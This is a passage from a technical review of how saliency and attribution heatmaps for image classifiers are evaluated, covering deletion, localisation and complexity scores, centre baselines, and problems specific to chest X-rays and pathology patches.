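Here $C$ is the class, $x'$ the altered image and $M$ the mask. The first term is the information the test is meant to measure, and the second is what the mask alone reveals. The third would offset the second, but it is zero if the network can detect exactly which pixels were replaced.

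The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, using the masks alone, without pixel values. With masks from one explanation method, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full pictures.

Their replacement test, remove and debias (ROAD), hides the mask by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

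$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

When a missing pixel's neighbours are also missing, the method solves the equations for all of them together, then adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect the averages. With a fixed fill, removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first gave unrelated rankings of eight explanation methods, with a rank correlation of −0.01. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 for one order of removal and 0.94 for the other. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time to score one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

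ROAD fills in removed pixels by averaging their neighbours, which assumes that neighbouring pixels are similar. This assumption suits CIFAR-10, where the correlation between direct neighbours is 0.89. It also suits a small lesion on smooth tissue, which the fill can erase convincingly. It suits a microscope slide less well, because averaging replaces fine texture with a smooth patch. In dSprites, removing the inside of a shape has no effect, because the fill makes it white again.

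ROAD also keeps ROAR's bias towards blurred heatmaps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heatmaps before scoring them. Blurring a finished heatmap cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own heatmaps brought their ROAR result level with those of two methods that produce smoother heatmaps.

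This doesn't prove that the blurred maps are worse explanations, because blurring may rank the pixels better by bringing out a pattern that noise had obscured, even though it adds no information. A comparison of two random masks is stronger evidence against ROAR. Song and colleagues removed half of each picture in a set of bird photographs, either as scattered pixels or as one rectangle. The retrained network's accuracy was 71 per cent with scattered pixels removed and 28 per cent with the rectangle removed. Neither mask was derived from a network, so ROAR gives compact masks better scores even when they explain nothing. This advantage should vary with the images, because a rectangle can hide a whole bird but leaves similar crops visible in a uniform field.

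### Can the scores recognise a random heatmap?

A heatmap of random numbers contains no information about the network, so it should rank clearly below real explanations on a good faithfulness score. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, using ten attribution methods, three vision transformers and three sets of everyday photographs. On four common removal scores, random heatmaps scored about as well as several advanced methods, and sometimes better.

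In one example, removing the 30 per cent of pixels ranked most relevant lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 for two real explanations and for the random one, so the rest of the curve could not separate them. The order of removal also mattered. Integrated Gradients came first on three scores based on removing the most relevant pixels first, but last on the one that starts with the least relevant.

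Wu and colleagues propose removing each group of pixels separately instead of cumulatively. Their score, SaCo, sorts the pixels into $K$ equal groups by attribution. If $s_i$ is the total attribution of group $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is the drop in confidence when only that group is missing, then

$$F=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\sigma_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}|s_i-s_j|},\qquad \sigma_{ij}=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if }\Delta_i\ge\Delta_j\\-1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

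For three groups with attributions 6, 3 and 1 and drops of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, the first pair is in the wrong order, which subtracts its attribution difference of 3. The other two pairs are in the right order, which adds their differences of 5 and 2. Dividing the total by the sum of all three differences gives a score of $4/10=0.4$. Random heatmaps score zero on average, because each pair is equally likely to be in the right or the wrong order.

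SaCo solves the saturated-curve problem but not the fill problem, because it replaces each group of pixels with the image's average colour. Its scores also depend on the number of groups, $K$. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than Integrated Gradients with 5 groups (0.166 against 0.159) but much lower with 20 (0.100 against 0.179).

### Infidelity

The removal scores above, apart from SaCo, use only the order of the pixels. Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also checks the size of the attributions. For a change $I$ to the image and an attribution $\Phi$, it compares the predicted change in the output with the real one:

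$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb E_{I}\Big[\big(I^\top\Phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower infidelity is better, but the score depends on which changes $I$ one tests. Take the earlier function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at $(1,2)$. Its gradient is $(2,1)$. Integrated Gradients gives $(1,1)$, or $(1,0.5)$ per unit of change, the form this formula needs. If $I=(1,2)$, which blanks both pixels, the output falls by 2. The gradient predicts a fall of 4, so its infidelity is 4, while Integrated Gradients correctly predicts 2 and has an infidelity of 0. For the smaller change $I=(0.1,0)$, the output falls by 0.2, which the gradient predicts exactly, while Integrated Gradients predicts 0.1.

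Yeh and colleagues prove this in general. Tiny changes to single pixels make the gradient the best possible explanation, blanking single pixels favours occlusion, and blanking random subsets of pixels drawn from a certain distribution favours the Shapley value. The choice of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best. For images they suggest blanking random squares, since scattered pixels are too easy to guess from their neighbours.

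Kowsar and colleagues changed the images with random noise and found that infidelity hardly differed between methods. The methods may be equally faithful, or the test may have been unable to distinguish them. The researchers also rescaled every heatmap to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. This turns the gradient $(2,1)$ into $(1,0)$, which no longer predicts how the output changes, even when the original did so perfectly.

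### Sensitivity, and predictions that change

Sensitivity, also from Yeh and colleagues, measures robustness. It is the largest change in the explanation when the image moves by at most a small distance $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}=\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\|$$

Lower sensitivity is better, on the assumption that nearly identical images should have nearly identical explanations. A heatmap that never changes gets a perfect score of zero, so sensitivity is meaningful only alongside a test of faithfulness. Kowsar and colleagues report a sensitivity of exactly zero for occlusion on one network and attribute it to the method's fixed sliding window. That cannot be the whole reason, because the same window gave 0.467 and 0.494 on the other two networks.

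An explanation should change if the prediction does. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, therefore keep only those image pairs for which a change $\tau$ leaves the predicted class the same:

$$\mathcal D_\tau=\{(x,\tau(x)) : \arg\max f(x)=\arg\max f(\tau(x))\}$$

The researchers rotate, shift, brighten, compress or add noise to each picture. For the remaining pairs of original and altered pictures, they average three measures: the visual similarity of the two heatmaps, the rank correlation of their scores, and the overlap between their 100 highest values. It is useful to look at each measure separately because they can differ widely. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM's rank correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.97, but the overlap of its highest values was only 0.31.

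The filter is sound, but the reported numbers should be read with caution. The average share of pairs that survived ranges from 0.1 to 34.5 per cent across the types of change, while the figure for ImageNet is 63.3 per cent. These results cannot both be right if they cover the same tests, because even the highest survival rates listed for the five types of change average only 41 per cent. For one of the other datasets, the researchers gave each network a new final layer but did not train that layer, so the network's predictions mean little.

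Comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel also penalises correct heatmaps when the picture moves. If a dog shifts 20 pixels to the right, a correct heatmap shifts with it, but the comparison counts this as instability. On tasks about position or orientation, shifting or rotating the picture also changes the correct answer, so a network that keeps its old prediction would be wrong but still pass the filter.

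### Localisation scores

The simplest localisation score is the one that Nishankar and colleagues used for their rankings: how often the heatmap's highest point falls inside a region that people have marked. Researchers call it the pointing game. A common alternative is the share of positive attribution inside the marked region $R$:

$$\mathrm{Mass}=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}\max(\phi_i,0)}{\sum_i\max(\phi_i,0)}$$

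Both assume that the network used the marked region. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the network recognised the car partly by the road, a heatmap that correctly highlights the road loses points. Computer-generated images whose relevant parts are known by construction reduce this problem but do not remove it, since a network can still learn a shortcut.

The score expected by chance also differs greatly between kinds of image. If a dog fills 60 per cent of a photograph, a random point hits it 60 per cent of the time, but if a lesion covers 1 per cent of a scan, a random point hits it only 1 per cent of the time. A score of 0.6 is therefore no better than chance on the photograph but 60 times better than chance on the scan.

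### Sparseness and complexity

A heatmap that highlights everything explains little, so some scores measure how concentrated the attribution is. Complexity is usually the entropy of the pixels' shares of the total:

$$p_i=\frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j|\phi_j|},\qquad \mathrm{Complexity}=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Lower values mean that fewer pixels dominate. Sparseness applies the Gini index, a measure of inequality, to the pixel scores. A third variant, effective complexity, counts the pixels whose scores exceed a threshold. All three are based on the assumption that an explanation is easier to understand when it relies on fewer pixels.

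In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) criticise these scores for treating every pixel independently. Shuffling a heatmap's pixels would turn a clear outline into noise but leave its entropy unchanged. One Grad-CAM cell stretched over 16 by 16 pixels of equal value has an entropy of $\ln 256\approx5.5$. Fifty scattered pixels of equal value have an entropy of $\ln 50\approx3.9$, so they count as less complex than the square.

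In the tests by Klein and colleagues, the three scores agreed almost perfectly, but that is weak evidence in their favour when they share a flaw. By these scores, LRP was the simplest of 17 methods on images and Grad-CAM came 12th on average, though Klein and colleagues judged Grad-CAM's maps to be more localised and less noisy. They suspect that the scores work on the tiny images they were proposed for but not on larger ones. The scores also depend on how much of the image the network uses. If a network recognises a forest from texture across a whole satellite picture, a faithful heatmap has to cover most of the picture, and all three scores will rate it as complex.

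## What do tests on everyday photographs show?

Researchers still test most new attribution methods on ImageNet. They can download networks that already classify its photographs well instead of training their own. Most of the photographs show a familiar object, so anyone can check whether a heatmap falls on it. People have also drawn boxes or outlines around the objects in several photograph collections, which makes localisation scores easy to compute. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method, tests it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. It also repeats the test used for a competing method, which keeps only five pictures per class, all classified with high confidence.

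### The centre of the picture as a rival method

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. *On the Distribution of Salient Objects in Web Images* (2015) found that the main object is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre, and that its distance from the centre follows a normal distribution. A method that always points at the centre, whatever the network or image, should therefore do quite well at localisation.

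Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) included this baseline in the pointing game in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. They used photographs with marked objects from PASCAL VOC, which covers 20 kinds of object, and COCO, whose objects are smaller. The figures are percentages of hits for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN.

| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult pictures | COCO, all | COCO, difficult pictures |
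|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.6 | 42.4 | 27.8 | 19.5 |
| Deconvolution, an early gradient-like method | 68.6 | 44.7 | 30.0 | 21.9 |
| Gradient | 72.3 | 56.8 | 35.0 | 29.4 |
| RISE | 86.4 | 78.8 | 54.7 | 50.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.4 | 82.3 | 57.3 | 52.3 |

Relative to the centre baseline in the first row, the gradient does about equally well on VOC and COCO, although its raw score is twice as high on VOC. It beats the centre by only 2.7 points out of a possible 30.4 on VOC, or 9 per cent of the available improvement, and achieves 10 per cent on COCO. Grad-CAM achieves 68 per cent on VOC and 41 per cent on COCO, so its advantage over the centre is real on both.

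For scores that need a whole heatmap, the equivalent baseline is a blob that is brightest at the centre and fades towards the edges. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) compared this blob with CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. On ImageNet, the test turns each heatmap into boxes and checks how well they match a box drawn by a person. The blob scored 48.9 and CAM 62.4. On OpenImages, another photograph collection, the blob scored 46.7, plain gradients 54.8 and Integrated Gradients 57.5, but SmoothGrad only 44.4. The researchers had blurred the gradient methods' heatmaps heavily because blurring raised their scores.

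The centre baseline also shows which objects make a useful test. *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions* (2016) evaluated heatmaps for the words of a caption, and these beat the baseline only slightly on average. The gain was larger for some categories, such as animals, perhaps because animals are off-centre more often than people.

### Why broad highlights score well

Broad heatmaps also have an advantage when objects are large. To compute intersection over union (IoU), a common localisation score, researchers keep the part of the heatmap above a threshold and divide the area it shares with the object's box by the total area the two cover. Suppose a dog's box fills half the picture, and the network recognises the breed from the head, which fills a tenth of the picture. A heatmap that highlights exactly the head has an IoU of $0.1/0.5=0.2$, while one that highlights the entire picture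 has an IoU of $0.5/1=0.5$.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on 1,401 VOC photographs. It tests a variant of Grad-CAM that keeps the spatial pattern of the gradients instead of averaging it away. The highest point of the variant's map fell inside the box in 94.7 per cent of the pictures, compared with 89.0 per cent for Grad-CAM, but its IoU was 26.1 per cent against 37.8. The researchers explain that a diffuse map covers a large box more fully than a focused one. The variant also adds a finer layer of the network, which improved the pointing-game score by 21 points for the smallest targets but by only 1 point for the largest. A coarse method therefore loses little on a test made up mostly of large objects.

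Researchers have tried to correct for size. *SL-CBM* (2026), a paper on networks that predict through human-named concepts, divides the shared area by the highlighted area alone. The head-only heatmap then scores 1 and the whole-picture one 0.5, but a single highlighted pixel anywhere in the box also scores 1. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report lift, the share of the heatmap inside the box divided by the share of the picture that the box fills, so a uniform heatmap has a lift of 1. Lift corrects for an object's size but not its position. If the object fills the middle quarter of the picture, a small centred blob gets the maximum lift of 4. Papers should therefore report the blob's score beside every localisation result.

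Good localisation doesn't guarantee good faithfulness scores. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) found that RISE did best in the pointing game, but suggested that its diffuse heatmaps may have worsened its deletion and insertion scores.

### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, tested faithfulness on ImageNet without any boxes. Their in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) has four steps:

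1. Divide the picture into 16 equal patches.
2. Delete one patch at a time, by setting it to zero after the usual colour normalisation, and record how far the class score drops.
3. Add up the heatmap's values within each patch.
4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the drops and the sums, and average it over all the pictures.

If $\phi_i(x_n)$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ in picture $x_n$, and $x_n^{m}$ is the picture without patch $p_m$, then

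$$\mathrm{IDSDS}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big\langle \textstyle\sum_{i\in p_m}\phi_i(x_n)\big\rangle_m,\;\big\langle f_c(x_n)-f_c(x_n^{m})\big\rangle_m\Big)$$

If four patches have attribution sums of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and score drops of 2.0, 2.5, 0.3 and −0.1, the rank correlation is 0.8, because only the top two patches are in the wrong order. Doubling every class score would not change the correlation, so IDSDS is better suited than the area under a deletion curve to comparing different networks.

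"In-domain" refers to the fine-tuning before the test, which gets the network used to holes, as retraining does in ROAR. Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned each network on ImageNet with one random patch deleted from half of the pictures. The test compares the intact picture with each of its 16 damaged copies, so intact and damaged pictures carry equal weight in both training and testing. The position of the hole is random and so reveals nothing about the class, which avoids the leak in ROAR. The test uses the same fine-tuned network for every attribution method.

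Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy on intact pictures slightly, from 76.1 to 76.9 per cent. When the researchers deleted from each picture the patch whose removal did the most damage, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 41.9 to 54.0 per cent. The test evaluates explanations of the fine-tuned network rather than the original, but the two networks' confidence in the correct class differed by only 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older CNN.

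### What the single-deletion test found

The table shows results for ResNet-50. Higher is better in every column, but the last column uses a different scale.

| Method | One patch deleted, original network | One patch deleted, fine-tuned network (IDSDS) | Patches deleted cumulatively, original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random-noise baseline | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.198 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 | 0.537 |
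| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.208 | 0.196 | 0.162 |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 | 0.480 |
| Gradient, absolute value | 0.183 | 0.127 | 0.196 |
| Gradient times input | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.124 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.090 | 0.049 | 0.224 |
| Gradient times input with SmoothGrad | −0.006 | −0.005 | 0.188 |

Grad-CAM leads clearly on the original network but falls just behind Integrated Gradients after fine-tuning, so part of its lead came from how the network reacted to holes in the images. The rankings before and after fine-tuning are otherwise similar, with a correlation of 0.89 across all the methods tested. Even the best score is about 0.25, which means the order of the patches in these heatmaps is only weakly related to their measured effects.

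Hesse and colleagues added SmoothGrad to three methods, and it lowered the IDSDS of all three. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, later ran the same test on 10,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks, and SmoothGrad averaged −0.015. It did poorly on this faithfulness test and worse than the centred blob on the OpenImages localisation test, although it had become popular because its maps looked clean. Under cumulative deletion, however, SmoothGrad improved both methods it was combined with (last column).

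The sign of an attribution also affects the scores. Taking absolute values lowered the IDSDS of Integrated Gradients with the noise baseline from 0.255 to 0.125 but raised its cumulative-deletion score from 0.198 to 0.273. Hesse and colleagues suspected that a heatmap computed on the intact picture becomes outdated as more patches are removed. When they recomputed the heatmap after every step, the signed versions of the gradient-based methods did best.

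The researchers then varied the network:

- **Backbone.** Most methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lower on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. On all 50,000 validation pictures, You measured 0.49, 0.25 and 0.14 respectively for Integrated Gradients with the noise baseline.
- **Depth and width.** Scores fell as the researchers went from an 18-layer ResNet to a 152-layer one, and for almost all methods when they widened the layers.
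- **Batch normalisation.** These layers rescale a network's internal values to a standard mean and spread. Removing them improved every method tested. Accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 76.9 to 75.1 per cent.
- **Bias terms.** These are constants that a network adds regardless of the input. Removing them as well improved almost all methods further, and accuracy fell to 73.3 per cent.

Bias terms cause trouble because part of the class score then comes from constants that belong to no pixel. In a ReLU network without them, multiplying the image by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the class score by $\alpha$ too. The gradient is then the same all along the line from black to the image, so Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline reduces to gradient times input, and the attributions add up to the whole score. The benefit of removing batch normalisation alone was a new finding, and Hesse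 and colleagues could not say whether it came from removing the bias terms inside those layers or from removing the rescaling.

BagNet-33, a network that scores small patches separately and averages the results, had the highest score, 0.797. This score calls for some caution because the test assumes that each patch has a separate effect, which is nearly true of BagNet by design but much less true of ordinary networks. Like occlusion, the test also misses redundant evidence, so it gives a poor score to a heatmap that correctly credits two interchangeable wheels.

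The patches are also coarse, at 56 by 56 pixels in a 224-pixel picture, so the test can't check anything finer. With 64 patches instead of 16, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06. The ranking was stable, with correlations of 0.90 or more when the researchers changed the number of patches and 0.96 or more when they changed the fill.

### Different questions about the same photograph

All these tests assume that the heatmap is an answer to "Why this class?". In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue that users often want to know something else. They classify users' questions by whether there is a comparison ("Why husky?" or "Why husky and not shih-tzu?") and by how specific the class is ("Why husky?" or "Why dog?").

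Most attribution methods can be used to compare two classes by applying them to the difference between the class scores, $f_A-f_B$. Suppose the fur adds 3 to both the husky and the shih-tzu score, while the blue eyes add 2 to the husky score only. The map for "Why husky?" gives the fur 3 and the eyes 2, while the map for "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" gives the fur 0 and the eyes 2. Both maps are correct, but the second would cover very little of a box drawn around the dog.

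Elisha and colleagues propose four faithfulness scores. To compute each one, they black out the pixels that the explanation ranks highest, in steps from 10 to 90 per cent of the image, and track the class probabilities. The probabilities of all the car classes should fall when the question is "Why car?", and the truck probabilities should also rise when it is "Why car and not truck?". The other two scores compare one class with a single rival or with the rest of its group. The groups come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, and contain at least five classes each.

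The tests covered eight established methods and Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), which extends Integrated Gradients to several network layers. Four of the eight ran on two CNNs and the other four on two transformers, while IIA ran on all four networks. The photographs came from ImageNet, VOC and COCO. The first three columns give scores on ResNet-50 for comparing a class with one rival, where higher is better. The last column gives the ordinary deletion score, where lower is better. Score-CAM is similar to Grad-CAM but uses masking instead of gradients.

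| Method | One rival, ImageNet | One rival, VOC | One rival, COCO | Deletion, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.07 | 25.45 | 24.98 | 11.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.64 | 22.79 | 21.86 | 14.73 |
| Score-CAM | 22.10 | 22.16 | 21.41 | 14.59 |
| SHAP | 15.91 | 16.38 | 16.10 | 20.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.48 | 13.76 | 13.48 | 18.45 |

The methods ranked in the same order on all three sets of photographs, but changing the question and its score swapped the ranks of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and of Grad-CAM and Score-CAM. The agreement across datasets is weaker evidence of generality than it seems, because Elisha and colleagues used a transformer's top ImageNet prediction as the correct label for VOC and COCO. The task and classes were therefore the same for all three datasets.

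The new scores also have problems. The one-rival score measures how far the winning class stays ahead of the runner-up after the evidence for the runner-up disappears. The winner is ahead from the start, so even a map that highlights an irrelevant corner earns a positive score. The "Why car?" score averages the drop in probability over at least five classes. Those probabilities add up to at most 1, so the average can't exceed 20 per cent, yet the reported values run from 26 to 47. If they are percentages, the actual calculation must have differed from the published formula. This weakens the researchers' conclusion that groups are easier to explain than single classes, because they reached it by comparing the sizes of the four scores.

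IIA's success also needs independent confirmation, since three of the paper's four authors helped invent the method. When IIA came only third on an older comparative score, they took this as a sign that the score was flawed.

### Should a heatmap match what people mark?

Boxes drawn by people are the right standard for heatmaps used to find objects, as in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. The dispute is about heatmaps meant to explain a network. *Less is More* (2025) holds that these should be judged "not by humans but by objective faithfulness metrics". Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that annotators record where an object is, not what the network used, so a faithful heatmap can miss the box.

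*Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) acknowledges that misses may be the most informative cases, because they can reveal that a classifier relies on the background. But it argues that a useful method should score about as well as existing ones, because their high scores suggest that the classifier relies largely on the objects. This argument is weaker for VOC, where pointing at the centre succeeds 70 per cent of the time, than for COCO, where Grad-CAM scores about twice as high as the centre baseline.

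Localisation tests that use human-drawn boxes also avoid the main weakness of deletion tests, because they need no fill value and never show the network a damaged picture. But a bad classifier can still pass. The network that told doctors from nurses by face and hairstyle would pass, because a box around the person contains both.

*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) recommends combining a box test with one that alters the picture, to detect classifiers that work well but in a counterintuitive way. Suppose a heatmap for "boat" highlights the water instead of the boat. If replacing the water lowers the boat score, the network probably uses the water. If the score stays the same, either the heatmap is wrong or other parts of the picture supply the same evidence. Replacing the water and those parts together can help to tell which.

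## What changes with medical and satellite images?

Medical and satellite images both belong to the specialised group, but they cause different, and in some respects opposite, problems for heatmaps. Anyone can draw a box around the dog in a photograph, but the finding on a chest X-ray may be a thin rim of air that only a radiologist can outline. A satellite image of farmland may have nothing to draw a box around, because fields fill the frame.

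### Chest X-rays and the average outline

In a pneumothorax, air has escaped into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Radiologists recognise it partly by the absence of normal lung texture, which should reach the edge of the rib cage. This causes a problem for any explanation method that covers parts of the image. Covering the dark rim of air with black changes almost nothing, so occlusion may give the rim a score near zero.

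Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight attribution methods on pneumothorax and pneumonia. They fine-tuned ImageNet networks on 8,646 X-rays for pneumothorax and 12,039 for pneumonia, then compared the heatmaps with outlines of the escaped air and boxes around the pneumonia. They used each pixel's attribution to predict whether the pixel lay inside the marked region, and scored the map by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect map scores 1, and a random map scores about the fraction of the image that the region fills.

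As a baseline, Arun and colleagues averaged all the outlines in their training and validation sets and used the result as the "heatmap" for every patient. This is a medical counterpart of the centred blob. Patients have their chests X-rayed in a few standard positions, so findings recur in the same places.

| Heatmap | Pneumothorax outlines | Pneumonia boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
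| Average mask, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to find the region | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients over connected regions, beat the average mask on either condition. The classifiers were not obviously at fault, since they scored a sick patient above a healthy one 89 and 94 per cent of the time on the two conditions. The explanation scores were much higher for pneumonia, but it was marked with boxes, which are bigger and simpler than the outlines used for pneumothorax. XRAI scored 58 per cent higher than the average mask on pneumothorax and only 12 per cent higher on pneumonia.

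Arun and colleagues also checked whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and measured the heatmap's similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. A method passed if the map from the fully randomised network was less similar to the original than two random patients' maps were to each other. XRAI, the method that localised best, failed on both conditions. On pneumothorax, its similarity was 0.814, above the threshold of 0.631. XRAI takes the shapes of its regions from the image, which explains part of the similarity.

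Some of the other results are too close to the threshold to mean much. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed with a score of 0.430, just below its threshold of 0.435. The plain gradient failed with 0.250, just above its threshold of 0.239, but it passed on pneumonia. Five methods failed on one set of chest X-rays and two on the other, although the network design was the same.

### Do heatmaps agree with radiologists?

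Radiologists' outlines are scarce. CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, has 224,316 images, but the expert outlines released with *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) cover 234 of them. The researchers ran their own test on another 668 X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and three others, who knew which findings each X-ray contained, then outlined the same ones. The researchers scored the second group's outlines and seven attribution methods against the first group's outlines.

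Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but it fell short of the second group of radiologists. Its overlap with the outlines (IoU) was 24 per cent lower on average and 76 per cent lower for lung lesions. Its highest point fell inside the outlines 29 per cent less often. The classifier recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, almost perfectly, yet Grad-CAM's highest point landed on one only 35.5 per cent of the time. Localisation was worse for small, long or irregular findings. Grad-CAM's coarse grid would produce this pattern, because one cell is far wider than a tube.

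On two findings, however, Grad-CAM overlapped with the outlines more than the radiologists did. For consolidation, where fluid or other material replaces the air in part of the lung, its overlap was 128 per cent higher. This is more a sign that radiologists outline diffuse findings differently than evidence that Grad-CAM works well. Even for an enlarged heart, the finding they agreed on most, the overlap between the two groups of radiologists was only 0.72. They agreed more about location than about edges, so Saporta and colleagues recommend reporting the pointing game alongside IoU.

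The study could not determine whether the classifier or the attribution method caused the poor overlap. The maps overlapped better when the classifier was more confident (rank correlation 0.285), but part of this correlation arose because the researchers blanked a map whenever the predicted probability fell below a threshold.

Heatmaps can also be compared with recordings of where radiologists look, which don't require outlines. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, tracked the eyes of five radiologists. On one score, heatmaps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. But radiologists also look at healthy tissue to rule things out, so their gaze covers much more than the evidence for the diagnosis, and so does a heatmap that matches it.

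Three-dimensional scans are harder still, because a lesion fills a smaller share of a volume than of a two-dimensional image. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from a three-dimensional CNN. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none highlighted the lesion's core.

Asking experts whether they find a heatmap useful is a weaker test. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists gave high ratings to guided backpropagation, a gradient method whose crisp maps partly reproduce the input image regardless of what the network has learned. A reader study therefore needs decoy maps. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), three radiologists rated 160 maps, including 10 random ones and 10 made from expert outlines.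 If the random maps are rated about as highly as the real ones, the ratings cannot be evidence about the network.

### Tubes, wires and writing on the film

Doctors treat many cases of pneumothorax with a chest tube that drains the air, so a tube on the X-ray is a strong hint that the patient has the condition. Much of the tube lies outside the outline of the air. Arun and colleagues point out that a classifier may use the tube, as well as signs that a patient is in hospital, such as the look of an X-ray from a portable machine. A faithful heatmap would then score lower on localisation, like the heatmap that highlights the road under a car.

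The choice of explanation method affects which shortcuts are visible. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* examined X-rays that a network had correctly classified as COVID-19. Grad-CAM and a finer gradient method both highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. The finer maps also showed heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and writing on the image.

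The researchers are right to call the wires and letters only possible shortcuts, because both have sharp edges. Arun and colleagues suspect that methods that fail the random-weights test respond more to contrast and sharpness than to what the network learned. Erasing the letters and rerunning the classifier would help show whether it relies on them. Choosing a fill is usually difficult, but it is easy if the letters are in a plain black corner, because black restores what would have been there.

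### Patch Camelyon: a check without outlines

Patch Camelyon, the lymph-node dataset in VTAB, allows a partial check on heatmaps even though nobody has outlined the relevant cells in each image. Each image is a 96-by-96-pixel patch of a stained tissue slide. The label is positive if the central 32 by 32 pixels contain at least one pixel of tumour. Tumour outside this central region does not affect the label.

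The central square is one ninth of the patch, so a uniform heatmap puts 11 per cent of its attribution there. Suppose a method puts 40 per cent there on positive patches. Its lift over the uniform heatmap is $0.40/0.111=3.6$, out of a possible 9. The method beats the uniform heatmap, but because the relevant square never moves, a small centred blob would get the full 9 on every patch.

Attribution outside the square is not necessarily a mistake either. Tumour cells grow in clusters, so tumour in the outer ring makes tumour in the centre more likely, and a network can learn to use that clue. A cell may also straddle the border, with a few pixels inside the square and most of its recognisable shape outside. Low resolution can also place attribution outside the square. On a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM grid, the grid cells that touch the central square cover about 41 by 41 pixels, so a map that spreads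 its attribution evenly over them has only $(32/41.1)^2\approx61$ per cent of it inside the square.

A better check would change the ring and leave the centre alone:

1. Take a positive patch that the network classifies correctly.
2. Replace its outer ring with the ring of a tumour-free patch, preferably from the same slide so that the stain matches.
3. Record how far the tumour score falls, and average over several donor patches.
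4. Repeat for many positive patches, and compute the rank correlation between these drops and the share of attribution that the heatmap puts in the ring.

If swapping the ring lowers the tumour score from 4.0 to 3.9 for one patch and from 4.0 to 1.5 for another, a faithful map should put more attribution in the second patch's ring. A map that always shows the same central blob fails this check, because its ring share is the same for every patch. The swap fills the ring with real tissue instead of black or grey, although the seam between the two patches may still disturb the network. Like occlusion, the check misses redundant evidence. If the centre is enough to produce the score on its own, swapping the ring changes nothing, even when the ring also contains tumour.

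This check works only for positive patches. A "no tumour" label applies to every cell in the square, so a heatmap has no particular cell to highlight.

### Vision transformers on blood cells and ultrasound

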